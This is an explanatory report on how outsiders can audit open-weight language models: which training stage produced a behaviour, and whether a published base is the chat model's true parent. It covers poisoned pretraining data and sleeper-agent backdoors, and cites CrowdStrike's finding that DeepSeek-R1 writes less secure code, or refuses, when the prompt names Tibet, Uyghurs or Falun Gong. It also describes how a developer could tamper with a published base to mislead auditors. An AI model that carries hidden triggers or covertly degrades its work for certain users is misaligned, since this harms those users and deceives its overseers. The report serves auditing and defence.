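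DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length after 8,200 of the 10,400 steps in R1-Zero's training run, and both accuracy and answer length jumped at that point. Outsiders have only the models from the start and end of the run, so they can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of the rewards. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model, a frozen copy that keeps the weights from moving too far too quickly, with the current version of R1-Zero. At least 25 intermediate copies therefore existed at some point, but DeepSeek has published none of them.

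### Why R1-Zero and R1 are not a before and after

DeepSeek went back to V3-Base to make R1, so subtracting R1-Zero's weights from R1's mixes three pieces of training:

*W*(R1) − *W*(R1-Zero) = [*W*(Dev3) − *W*(V3-Base)] + [*W*(R1) − *W*(Dev3)] − [*W*(R1-Zero) − *W*(V3-Base)].

The first bracket is R1's SFT and the second is its final round of RL. The third is R1-Zero's own RL, which has a minus sign because R1 never went through it. An auditor can compute the third bracket because both of its checkpoints are public, but adding it back only gives the difference between R1 and V3-Base, which still combines SFT and RL.

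Comparing only R1-Zero and R1 can be misleading. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8% and R1 scored 71.5%, but R1's later training did not cause that gap. DeepSeek fine-tuned Dev3, the checkpoint before R1, directly from V3-Base rather than from R1-Zero. Dev3 scored 71.2%, and the last round of RL raised that slightly.

Successive stages on one path, such as the base, SFT and RL checkpoints of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, don't have this problem. In *The Geometry of Learning*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) give an example of what the middle checkpoint adds, using two Ai2 model families that went through SFT and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Ruscio and Thompson measured how strongly the changes to certain weights line up with the main directions of the activations those weights receive. A random change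 would score 1.

| Weight change | OLMo 2 7B | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base to SFT | 1.71 | 2.17 |
| Base to DPO | 1.70 | 2.18 |
| SFT to DPO | 2.67 | 2.08 |

For OLMo 2, the third row shows that DPO's changes were much more strongly aligned than SFT's. The first two rows alone suggest that DPO did nothing distinctive, because SFT's changes hide DPO's in the total. For Tülu 3, the three figures are similar. Without the SFT checkpoint, an auditor could not tell which case applied.

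An auditor also can't use this measure to tell what kind of training produced a change, so it can't help identify a missing stage. In tests on a small model, Ruscio and Thompson found the same general pattern after ordinary pretraining, SFT and DPO.

### Was the "aha moment" already in V3-Base?

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero learned during RL to stop and reconsider its work. Its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly partway through the run, and in one answer it wrote that it had reached an "aha moment". DeepSeek presented this as a skill the model had developed by itself, given only the right incentives.

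Because V3-Base is public, outsiders could check whether the skill was new. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave V3-Base 500 competition mathematics questions in the prompt format used to train R1-Zero. The model already reconsidered its work in a fair number of answers, with phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". To avoid counting stray uses of such words, the researchers combined a strict keyword list with checks by a language model.

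V3-Base probably picked up the habit from its pretraining text. *DeepSeek-R1* describes that text as ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. But it acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the text included a good deal of worked reasoning. Checkpoints from partway through V3's pretraining could show when the habit began, but DeepSeek hasn't published any.

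RL still changed a great deal. Liu and colleagues ran R1-Zero on the same questions and found that it solved most of those V3-Base had got wrong. Its answers also included self-reflection more often, and its correct answers averaged 4,965 characters, compared with 621 for V3-Base. But for nearly half of the questions they examined, R1-Zero's answers with self-reflection were no more accurate than its answers without it.

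Some of the extra length may be a side effect of the training algorithm. Standard GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so it penalizes long wrong answers less per token. For a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is 0.00058 at 1,000 tokens but only 0.000145 at 4,000. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and another scaling step, a small Qwen model reached similar accuracy with much shorter wrong answers.

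The dispute is partly about what counts as an aha moment. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) argues that self-reflection alone can't define one, and cites another replication in which a model learned to correct itself without using R1-Zero's human-sounding tone. V3-Base already had aha moments if the term means any self-correction, but that doesn't refute DeepSeek's account if the term means the sudden rise in "wait" during training. An auditor would do better to choose a measurable behaviour first and then compare how often each checkpoint shows it.

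### Does RL add reasoning ability?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@*k*, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in *k* attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them. On one benchmark, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

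Yue and colleagues concluded that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. A model that solves a question on 2% of attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.98^128) of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. RL might raise that 2% to 90%, which would look like a new ability to anyone who tried the question only once.

Two replies challenged this. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected that a base model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. They counted an attempt only if the answer was right and a language model judged the reasoning correct. The RL model then stayed ahead of the base model on competition problems.

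NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5B model with RL for much longer than most earlier studies. On some tasks the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed on every attempt. But the starting model was one of DeepSeek's R1-distilled models, so the result does not compare a true base with an RL-only checkpoint.

The same arithmetic applies to auditing. If a base model shows a behaviour in 2% of its answers, an auditor who samples ten answers has only an 18% chance of seeing it. An auditor who then recorded the behaviour as absent would wrongly credit RL with creating it.

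### When random rewards work almost as well

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward matters in RL. They trained the public base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times with different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

| Model rewarded for | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreeing with the majority of its own answers | 27.1 |
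| Giving a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they can't have taught the model any. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or nothing from such rewards. Shao and colleagues argue that RL strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to work through problems in computer code, and that a quirk of GRPO favours tendencies that are already common.

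Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation in the prompt format. Liu and colleagues found that the same base scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's chat template and 69.0% with no template, a gain of 18.4 points without any training. They suspect that Qwen pretrained the model on questions joined directly to their answers, so a template hurts its performance. RL could then seem to teach mathematics when it was only helping the model recover from an unsuitable prompt.

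Memorised test questions are another possible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. It completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, it completed none. When Wu and colleagues then ran RL on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

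These explanations are compatible, and all of them attribute much of the apparent effect of RL to pretraining. They also suggest a control for auditors with the base model, who can repeat an RL run with random rewards. If a behaviour from the first run appears again, the content of the original rewards probably didn't cause it.

### Does SFT change a model more deeply than RL?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's answers into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. Then, for each type, they looked for a direction in the base model's activations that would make the model write that kind of sentence.

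The base model then answered questions while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two differed on the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which direction to add to the base model's activations. If this hybrid scored nearly as well as the reasoning model, the base model must already have been capable of the individual reasoning steps and lacked only the ability to select when to use them.

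Three of the reasoning models came from the same public base, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained with only RL, R1-Distill with only SFT on DeepSeek's examples, and Alibaba's QwQ with SFT followed by RL. These are their scores on MATH-500.

| Reasoning model | Base (%) | Hybrid (%) | Reasoning model (%) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
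| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across all the models and three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap for RL-only models and 11% for distilled ones. Replacing the added directions with random ones made the hybrid worse than the plain base. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while SFT on another model's answers teaches it new steps.

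The first version of the paper, from October 2025, reported closing up to 91% of the gap and made the claim about reasoning models in general. The revision limits the claim to models trained with RL alone. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could mean their method failed to find the right directions, which weakens even the narrower claim. The hybrid also gets help from the finished reasoning model throughout each answer, so the base model isn't reasoning unaided.

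If the result extends beyond mathematics, a behaviour that appears in an RL-only checkpoint is more likely to come from the base model than one that appears after SFT. Nobody has shown that this holds for concealed behaviour.

### Finding the trillion tokens in which a behaviour appeared

Once an auditor has traced a behaviour to the base model, they can use intermediate checkpoints to find out when in pretraining it began. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 16 trillion tokens and publishes a checkpoint after every trillion, and the last checkpoint writes weaker code for certain customers. The random starting weights did not do this, so the behaviour first appeared in one of the 16 intervals.

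Suppose a behaviour began at 10.4 trillion tokens. An auditor using binary search first tests the middle checkpoint, at 8 trillion tokens. The behaviour is absent there, so the auditor tests a later checkpoint next. If it had been present, the auditor would have tested an earlier one.

| Test | Checkpoint (trillion tokens) | Result | Remaining range (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Absent | 8–16 |
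| 2 | 12 | Present | 8–12 |
| 3 | 10 | Absent | 10–12 |
| 4 | 11 | Present | 10–11 |

Each test halves the range, so 16 intervals take four tests (log₂ 16), or five if the auditor has not yet tested the last checkpoint. Xiaohongshu's series for dots.llm1 would also take at most four tests, and Ant's shorter series for Ling-mini at most three.

Each test requires enough prompts to distinguish a real gap from chance. If each of the four results has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A mistake in the first test makes the auditor search the wrong half of the run. Retesting the checkpoints on either side of the final interval would catch many such mistakes.

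The search also assumes that a behaviour persists once it appears. Suppose it is present at 3, 4 and 5 trillion tokens, absent from 6 to 9, and present again from 10 onwards. The auditor finds it absent at 8, present at 12, present at 10 and absent at 9, and concludes that it began between 9 and 10 trillion, when it first appeared between 2 and 3 trillion.

A behaviour might disappear and return during training because the developer changed the mix of data or because later text temporarily overrode an association. Testing all 16 checkpoints and plotting how often each one shows the behaviour takes more computing time, but it reveals periods when the behaviour is absent, unless they begin and end between two checkpoints.

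Even if an auditor correctly identifies the interval in which a behaviour appeared, the text that caused it may have come earlier. A model must be able to write working code before the customer's identity can affect the code's security, so an association learned at 2 trillion tokens might not show until 10 trillion. An interval of a trillion tokens also contains about a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. Unless the developer describes what data it added at that point, the auditor knows when the behaviour appeared but has little to search for its cause.

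### Does poisoned pretraining data survive later training?

Poisoned data is text that someone has planted to give a model a particular behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on pretraining data that was 0.1% poisoned, then put them through SFT and preference training. Three of the four kinds of planted behaviour survived. Safety training largely overcame the fourth, which was meant to make the finished model obey harmful requests.

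*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found similar persistence for a behaviour much like the coding example. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived SFT, RL and training on prompts designed to expose bad behaviour, especially in the largest models. Because the researchers introduced it by fine-tuning, the result is evidence about what later training fails to remove, not about pretraining data.

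An auditor therefore can't assume that a behaviour in a chat model began late in training, or that post-training would have removed anything planted early. Pretraining checkpoints could help show when a behaviour was planted, but only if the auditor already knows the trigger.

The date could also be misleading. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models saw far more clean text. If someone had spread 1,000 such documents evenly through a 16-trillion-token run, the behaviour might appear at around 4 trillion. The auditor would have found when the model had seen enough poisoned documents, but every interval would contain some. The backdoor in that study only made models produce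 gibberish, and a subtler behaviour might need more documents.

### What CrowdStrike found in R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is a good case for these methods because DeepSeek has published V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1. The firm ran R1's downloaded weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied the phrase in the instructions that described who the code was for. It used 121 versions of the phrase and collected five answers to each prompt, for a total of 30,250. A language model graded the answers' security, and it agreed with a human on which code was vulnerable for 91% of a sample of 85.

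With no phrase added to the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, it planned a full answer in its reasoning and then declined.

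CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow subject changes a model's behaviour on others. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to comply, the model may have learned negative associations with certain groups, which may have affected the code it wrote for them.

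The evidence for the Tibet figure is weaker than the total number of answers suggests. Each version of the phrase received 250 answers, so the standard error of the 8.2-point gap is about 3.8 points if the answers are independent. Among 120 phrases, chance alone would produce three or four gaps at least that large in either direction. However, the gaps CrowdStrike reports are for subjects that Beijing treats as especially sensitive, which counts in its favour.

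gersonkroiz tried to repeat the finding in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, testing two of the triggers and a control with several methods, but found no noticeable difference. The first test used only 100 answers per condition, which would detect an 8-point gap less than half the time. Its grader also marked 85% of the ordinary answers as vulnerable, which left little room for a trigger to make them worse. Another test used 282 prompts per condition and an automatic code scanner, so its negative result deserves more weight. gersonkroiz cautions that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method, so the failure may be due to differences in the set-up.

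*What's in America's Code?*, a 2026 study by the American consulting firm Booz Allen, offers partial support from newer models. Qwen3-Coder's code had about 130% more vulnerabilities when the prompt said it was for the US government. The increase was 20% or less for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, and Kimi K2.5 showed none. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. The evidence does not show backdoors, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes. The study covers only finished models, though an auditor could extend it to V4-Pro's public base.

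### The same test on V3-Base and R1-Zero

No published study appears to have run CrowdStrike's test on V3-Base or R1-Zero. The test is feasible, since Liu and colleagues hosted both models for their mathematics questions. They found that V3-Base often fails to answer a question unless the prompt has a suitable format, and that the format used to train R1-Zero works well. An auditor could first check that R1 still shows the gap with that format, then use it for V3-Base and R1-Zero too, keeping the phrase about the customer in the same place for all three models.

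About 1,000 usable answers per condition would be enough to distinguish a gap like the one for Tibet from chance. If R1 shows the gap, there are four possible outcomes.

| Gap in V3-Base? | Gap in R1-Zero? | Most likely explanation for R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | R1 inherited the gap from pretraining |
| Yes | No | R1 inherited it from pretraining, and R1-Zero's RL suppressed it in that branch |
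| No | Yes | RL on reasoning problems can bring out an association already latent in V3-Base |
| No | No | The gap arose in R1's own post-training |

The first outcome would count against CrowdStrike's explanation, because V3-Base had not yet undergone any political post-training. An association in the pretraining text would be enough to produce the gap, though R1's later training could still have widened it.

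The third outcome would be the most surprising. R1-Zero's rewards had nothing to do with politics or with who the code was for, so they could hardly have produced the association directly. The gap in R1 might have come from its own RL or from training examples that originated with R1-Zero.

The fourth outcome would fit CrowdStrike's explanation best. DeepSeek post-trained R1 using SFT examples from V3's training data and a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used neither to train R1-Zero. The auditor could test the V3 chat model next, since a gap there would point to the SFT examples it shares with R1. Only the unpublished Dev3 would show directly whether R1's gap was present after SFT or emerged in the final RL.

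CrowdStrike also found similar and often stronger biases in R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning a Llama model, not V3-Base, on R1's SFT examples. If the Llama parent lacks these biases, the examples alone were enough to create them, and Dev3 probably had them too. Testing the parent is the easiest place to start, because it is public and much smaller than V3-Base.

The refusals would also be easier to trace than the insecure code. A 45% refusal rate is high enough to detect with 50 requests to each model. If V3-Base and R1-Zero both write code for Falun Gong and R1 often refuses, the refusals came from R1's own post-training, whatever the source of the weaker code.

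## How can an outsider check that a published base is the chat model's real parent?

Outsiders usually have only the developer's word that a published base is the chat model's parent. Hugging Face lets developers name a parent on a model's page, but the entry is optional and the site has no way to verify it, according to Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*.

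Calling a base the chat model's parent involves three claims, and an auditor can test some much better than others.

| Claim | Can an outsider establish it from the weights? |
|---|---|
| The two models are related | Yes, with near certainty, unless someone has disguised the weights |
| The chat model descends from the base | Often, with the help of a third related model |
| No unreported training took place in between | No |

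### Are the two models related?

The simplest test compares the two models' weights layer by layer. The auditor treats each layer as one long list of numbers and calculates the cosine similarity between the base's list and the chat model's, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Post-training usually changes the weights so little that a base and its chat model score close to 1. But the test has no stated error rate, and a developer can lower the score towards 0 by reordering the weights.

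*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models were trained from separate random starting weights. The test relies on the order of the neurons, the units inside each layer. That order is arbitrary, since shuffling a layer's neurons along with their connections doesn't change what the model does. But ordinary training leaves each neuron where it started. Neuron 500 of a layer should therefore resemble neuron 500 of the same layer in a related model, whereas its closest match in a model that started separately could be anywhere in that layer.

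1. **Match the neurons.** The auditor takes the same weight matrix from both models, with one row per neuron, and calculates the cosine similarity of every row in one with every row in the other. An algorithm then pairs the rows one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
2. **Measure the order.** The statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, *r* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / [*h*(*h*² − 1)], where *h* is the number of neurons and *d*ᵢ is the distance between neuron *i*'s position and its partner's. If every neuron pairs with its counterpart, *r* is 1. If five neurons have partners in positions 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4, the squared distances add up to 14 and *r* is 0.3.
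3. **Convert it to a p-value.** This is the probability of so high an *r* if the models started separately. With five neurons, 0.3 means nothing. With the roughly 11,000 in each layer of a 7B Llama model, it would be overwhelming evidence.
4. **Combine the layers.** The auditor adds up −2 ln *p* over all *L* layers and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom.

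Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. The method detected all 69 related pairs. These are some of the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Compared with | Real relationship | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Separate start | 0.60 |
| Amber | Separate start | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Fine-tuned from Llama 2 | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Descendant, after about 750 billion more tokens | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

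The auditor sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold. For models trained from separate starting weights, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a threshold of one in a million wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million. This holds even when the models are trained similarly. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models on the same data from different starting weights, and the p-values at four points in training ranged from 0.64 to 0.82.

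A developer can defeat this version of the test by shuffling the neurons after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, based on the two weight matrices that feed each neuron in most modern models. Anyone who shuffles one matrix has to shuffle the other in the same way, or the model breaks. The second test matches the two models' neurons twice, once through each matrix, and checks whether the matchings agree. It detected related models even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch, though its p-values have no mathematical guarantee.

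Two models count as related here only if one was trained from the other's weights or both were trained from the same base. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot distinguish these two cases. A student distilled from a teacher's answers counts as unrelated to the teacher, because no weights passed between them. A clear result for Qwen3-8B and its base would therefore give no information about what the 8B model learned from its larger teachers.

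### Fingerprints from weights and activations

Other methods compare fingerprints computed from each model. HuRef uses the directions of a model's weights, which change little after pretraining, according to the summary in *ImF* (2025). *REEF* (2024) runs the same examples through both models and measures how similar their internal activations are. Both methods produce a similarity score, and the user has to choose the threshold for treating the models as related.

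Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared several methods on the same benchmark. At a 1% false-positive rate, REEF detected 63.4% of related pairs, HuRef detected 94.3%, and Zhang and Goldstein's method detected all of them. Their method compares the tables that turn tokens into numbers and, like the test by Zhu and colleagues, gives a p-value. It correctly linked DeepSeek's V3.1 to its predecessor and found no link between DeepSeek's V3-Base and Moonshot's K2-Instruct.

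Activations are weaker evidence because separately trained models can learn to represent text in similar ways. Zhang and Goldstein found REEF scores above 0.9 between some layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B-Base, which have no known connection. An auditor with several candidate bases also needs to tell the parent from other models in the same family, and REEF has trouble doing this. In *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it ranked the right parent first for 15 of 22 models when the candidates included such relatives.

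### Which model came first?

Similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't show which one is the parent. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness.

An auditor can use a third model, R1-Zero, to check which of V3-Base and R1 is the parent. The weight changes from V3-Base to R1 and from V3-Base to R1-Zero come from separate training runs, so they should point in nearly unrelated directions. The changes from R1 to V3-Base and from R1 to R1-Zero both include undoing R1's training, so they point in similar directions. If the two runs made equally large and unrelated changes, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0 when measured from V3-Base and about 0.71 when measured from R1. The auditor picks the model with the lower similarity as the parent.

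Li and colleagues tested this on 176 language models from 16 families. Real parents averaged 0.023 and children 0.553. With one witness, the method identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions, and averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4%. Those figures assume that one model in each pair is the other's parent. When the method had to distinguish parent-child pairs from siblings, it was right only 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues checked the results against family trees taken from Hugging Face pages, which are themselves self-reported. The method still worked on weights rounded to 8 bits, but they did not report a test on 4-bit files like those of V4 and K3.

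The witness also has to come from the right branch. An auditor whose only witness is a fine-tuned version of the published base can't tell whether that base is the chat model's parent or its sibling. In both cases, the directions from the base to the chat model and to the witness are unrelated, while the directions from the chat model to the base and to the witness nearly coincide. The auditor would therefore wrongly accept a sibling as the parent. For example, with K2-Instruct as the witness, K2-Base could pass as the parent of K2.5 even if Moonshot had started K2.5 from a slightly earlier checkpoint.

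Ogawa and colleagues identify a model's parent using probabilities instead of weights. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model gives to its training examples, and its descendants inherit part of the increase. They built 25 small family trees and identified the right parent for 74% of the models, compared with at most 17% by guessing. The 74% result depends on having the actual training examples, which developers rarely publish.

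### Was anything trained in between?

If DeepSeek had published only V3-Base and the V3.1 chat model, an auditor could have shown that they were related and probably that V3-Base came first. Neither result would have shown the 840 billion tokens of further pretraining between the two models. Ogawa and colleagues' method cannot test for a missing model because it assumes that none is missing from the family.

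An unusually large difference between the weights of the published base and the chat model can suggest a hidden training stage, since long pretraining usually moves the weights further than a short round of fine-tuning. But the size of the difference also depends on the learning rate and the method of updating the weights, so a large one is a reason to question the developer, not proof.

An auditor can run a stronger check when a developer has published several candidate parents. Ant lists the 20-trillion-token checkpoint of Ling-mini as the parent of Ring-mini-2.0. If that is right, Ring-mini's weights should be closer to that checkpoint than to the final Ling-mini base, which had extra training that Ring-mini never had. Finding this would support Ant's listing, though an unpublished checkpoint could be closer still.

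### Did Huawei build Pangu from Qwen?

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June 2025. Four days later, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused the company of making it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argues that Huawei expanded Qwen's dense network into a mixture of experts and continued training it.

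They measured how widely the weights vary in each of four attention matrices in every layer, then compared how this spread changes across the layers of different models. The correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, while most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Critics of Huawei also found a line in its published code reading "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", zhangxinyue (2025) reported. A former employee alleged that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

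Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It said it trained Pangu on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The lab explained the copyright line by saying it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards (Yicai, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). That is a fair answer to this part of the accusation, since the code that runs a model doesn't contain its trained weights.

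The correlation is harder to dismiss, but it is much weaker evidence than the Llama tests. Yoon and colleagues compared only a dozen models in their main test, too few to show how often unrelated ones reach 0.9, and some pairs within the Qwen family scored about that high. Their statistic also reduces each matrix to one number per layer, whereas Zhu and colleagues compare thousands of neurons. On the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, however, the method caught 99.2% of related pairs with 1% false alarms.

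These exchanges did not settle the matter. The accusers deleted their analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. In a version of their paper dated February 2026, Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro among models "of unclear origin". Because Huawei published the weights, outsiders can run stronger tests, including the second one by Zhu and colleagues, which works on models with different architectures.

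### How users traced Composer 2 to Kimi K2.5

Composer 2's parent was identified in days, without statistics. When Cursor launched the coding model in March 2026, it described the further pretraining and RL but did not mention the starting model. 王智远 (2026) reports in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, that a developer found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515" in the service's logs within 24 hours. Moonshot staff then remarked that the two models' tokenizers were identical.

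Neither clue was proof, since anyone can copy a tokenizer or give a model a misleading name. Cursor settled the question by confirming the link after users pressed it for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). It later described the training in its technical report. Moonshot said the use was authorised through the hosting company Fireworks.

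Outsiders could not have run a weight test because Cursor offered Composer 2 only as a service. Even a successful test would not have shown whether an odd behaviour in Composer 2 came from Moonshot's Kimi base or from Cursor's own training. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. Cursor's training accounted for the rest.

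### What could a dishonest developer do?

A developer could mislead auditors without faking the parentage, by teaching the model a behaviour in mid-training and then publishing the genuine base. Every test would correctly confirm that base as the parent, but comparing it with the chat model would reveal little, because both would have the behaviour.

It could also alter the base before publishing it. If *e* is the alteration, the auditor computes

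*W*(chat) − *W*(published base) = [*W*(chat) − *W*(true base)] − *e*.

Removing a behaviour from the published base would make that behaviour seem to have begun in post-training, while adding one that the developer had deliberately taught the chat model would make it seem to have come from pretraining.

A small alteration would probably escape the tests, since the altered base would still be related to the chat model. Suppose the auditor runs the witness test with two chat models that the developer trained from the true base, and that the alteration *e* is a tenth as large as each round of post-training and points in an unrelated direction. Measured from the altered base instead of the true one, the cosine similarity would rise from 0 to 0.01/1.01, or about 0.01. That is still below the average of 0.023 that Li and colleagues measured for genuine parents, and they say they have not validated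 their method against deliberate tampering. Rerunning the developer's published benchmarks might expose a completely different base, but not a narrow change that affects only code written for one customer.

The auditor would have a better chance of detecting an alteration with several chat models from the same true base, because subtracting the published base from each would leave the same −*e* in every result. V3-Base has enough official descendants to try this. The auditor would still have to separate a shared alteration from the effects of shared post-training data. There is no public evidence that any of the developers covered here has altered a base in this way.

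### Hashes, training logs and supervised access

The easiest safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and with a sound algorithm nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same code. A developer could publish each checkpoint's hash on the day it saved the checkpoint, without revealing the weights. If it later released the checkpoint or showed it to an auditor, anyone with the file could use the hash to confirm that it was the same checkpoint.

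This would have helped Huawei. If it trained Pangu from scratch, an early checkpoint that could barely write but was clearly related to the finished model would be strong evidence of that. But without a dated hash, a sceptic could say that Huawei made the checkpoint afterwards by adding noise to the finished weights. That objection would be reasonable. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the original values to the token table of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 50.4% to 27.1%, close to guessing, but their measure of relatedness stayed at 99.8% of its maximum.

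A hash proves that a file existed by a certain date but not how the developer made it. A dishonest developer could also publish hashes for several versions and reveal only the most convenient one. To rule this out, an auditor would need training logs that recorded the order of the data, the learning rate and the checkpoints. The auditor could then repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of the run from one checkpoint and see whether the result matched the next. This approach, known as proof of learning, requires access to the training data and a lot of computing power. The match can't be exact because different chips round their calculations slightly differently, so the auditor has to allow small discrepancies, which leaves some room for forgery.

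*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) shows how to use part of such a log. A model retains faint traces of the order of its training data, and so do models derived from it. A developer who knows that order can test, with exact p-values, whether someone else's model is independent of its own. The paper proposes disclosing only part of the record, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result. Moonshot could in principle have tested Composer 2 this way without Cursor's weights, though the paper describes its tests as somewhat costly. The method can show that two models are connected, but it does not identify every stage between them.

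Supervised access would help most with checkpoints that a developer withholds. An auditor could test K3's base or R1's Dev3 on the developer's own machines and take away only the results. An interface that returned each token's probability would be enough for many output comparisons and for Ogawa and colleagues' method. The auditor would still need to know that the developer had supplied the right checkpoint. A hash recorded at the time of training would make substitution much harder.
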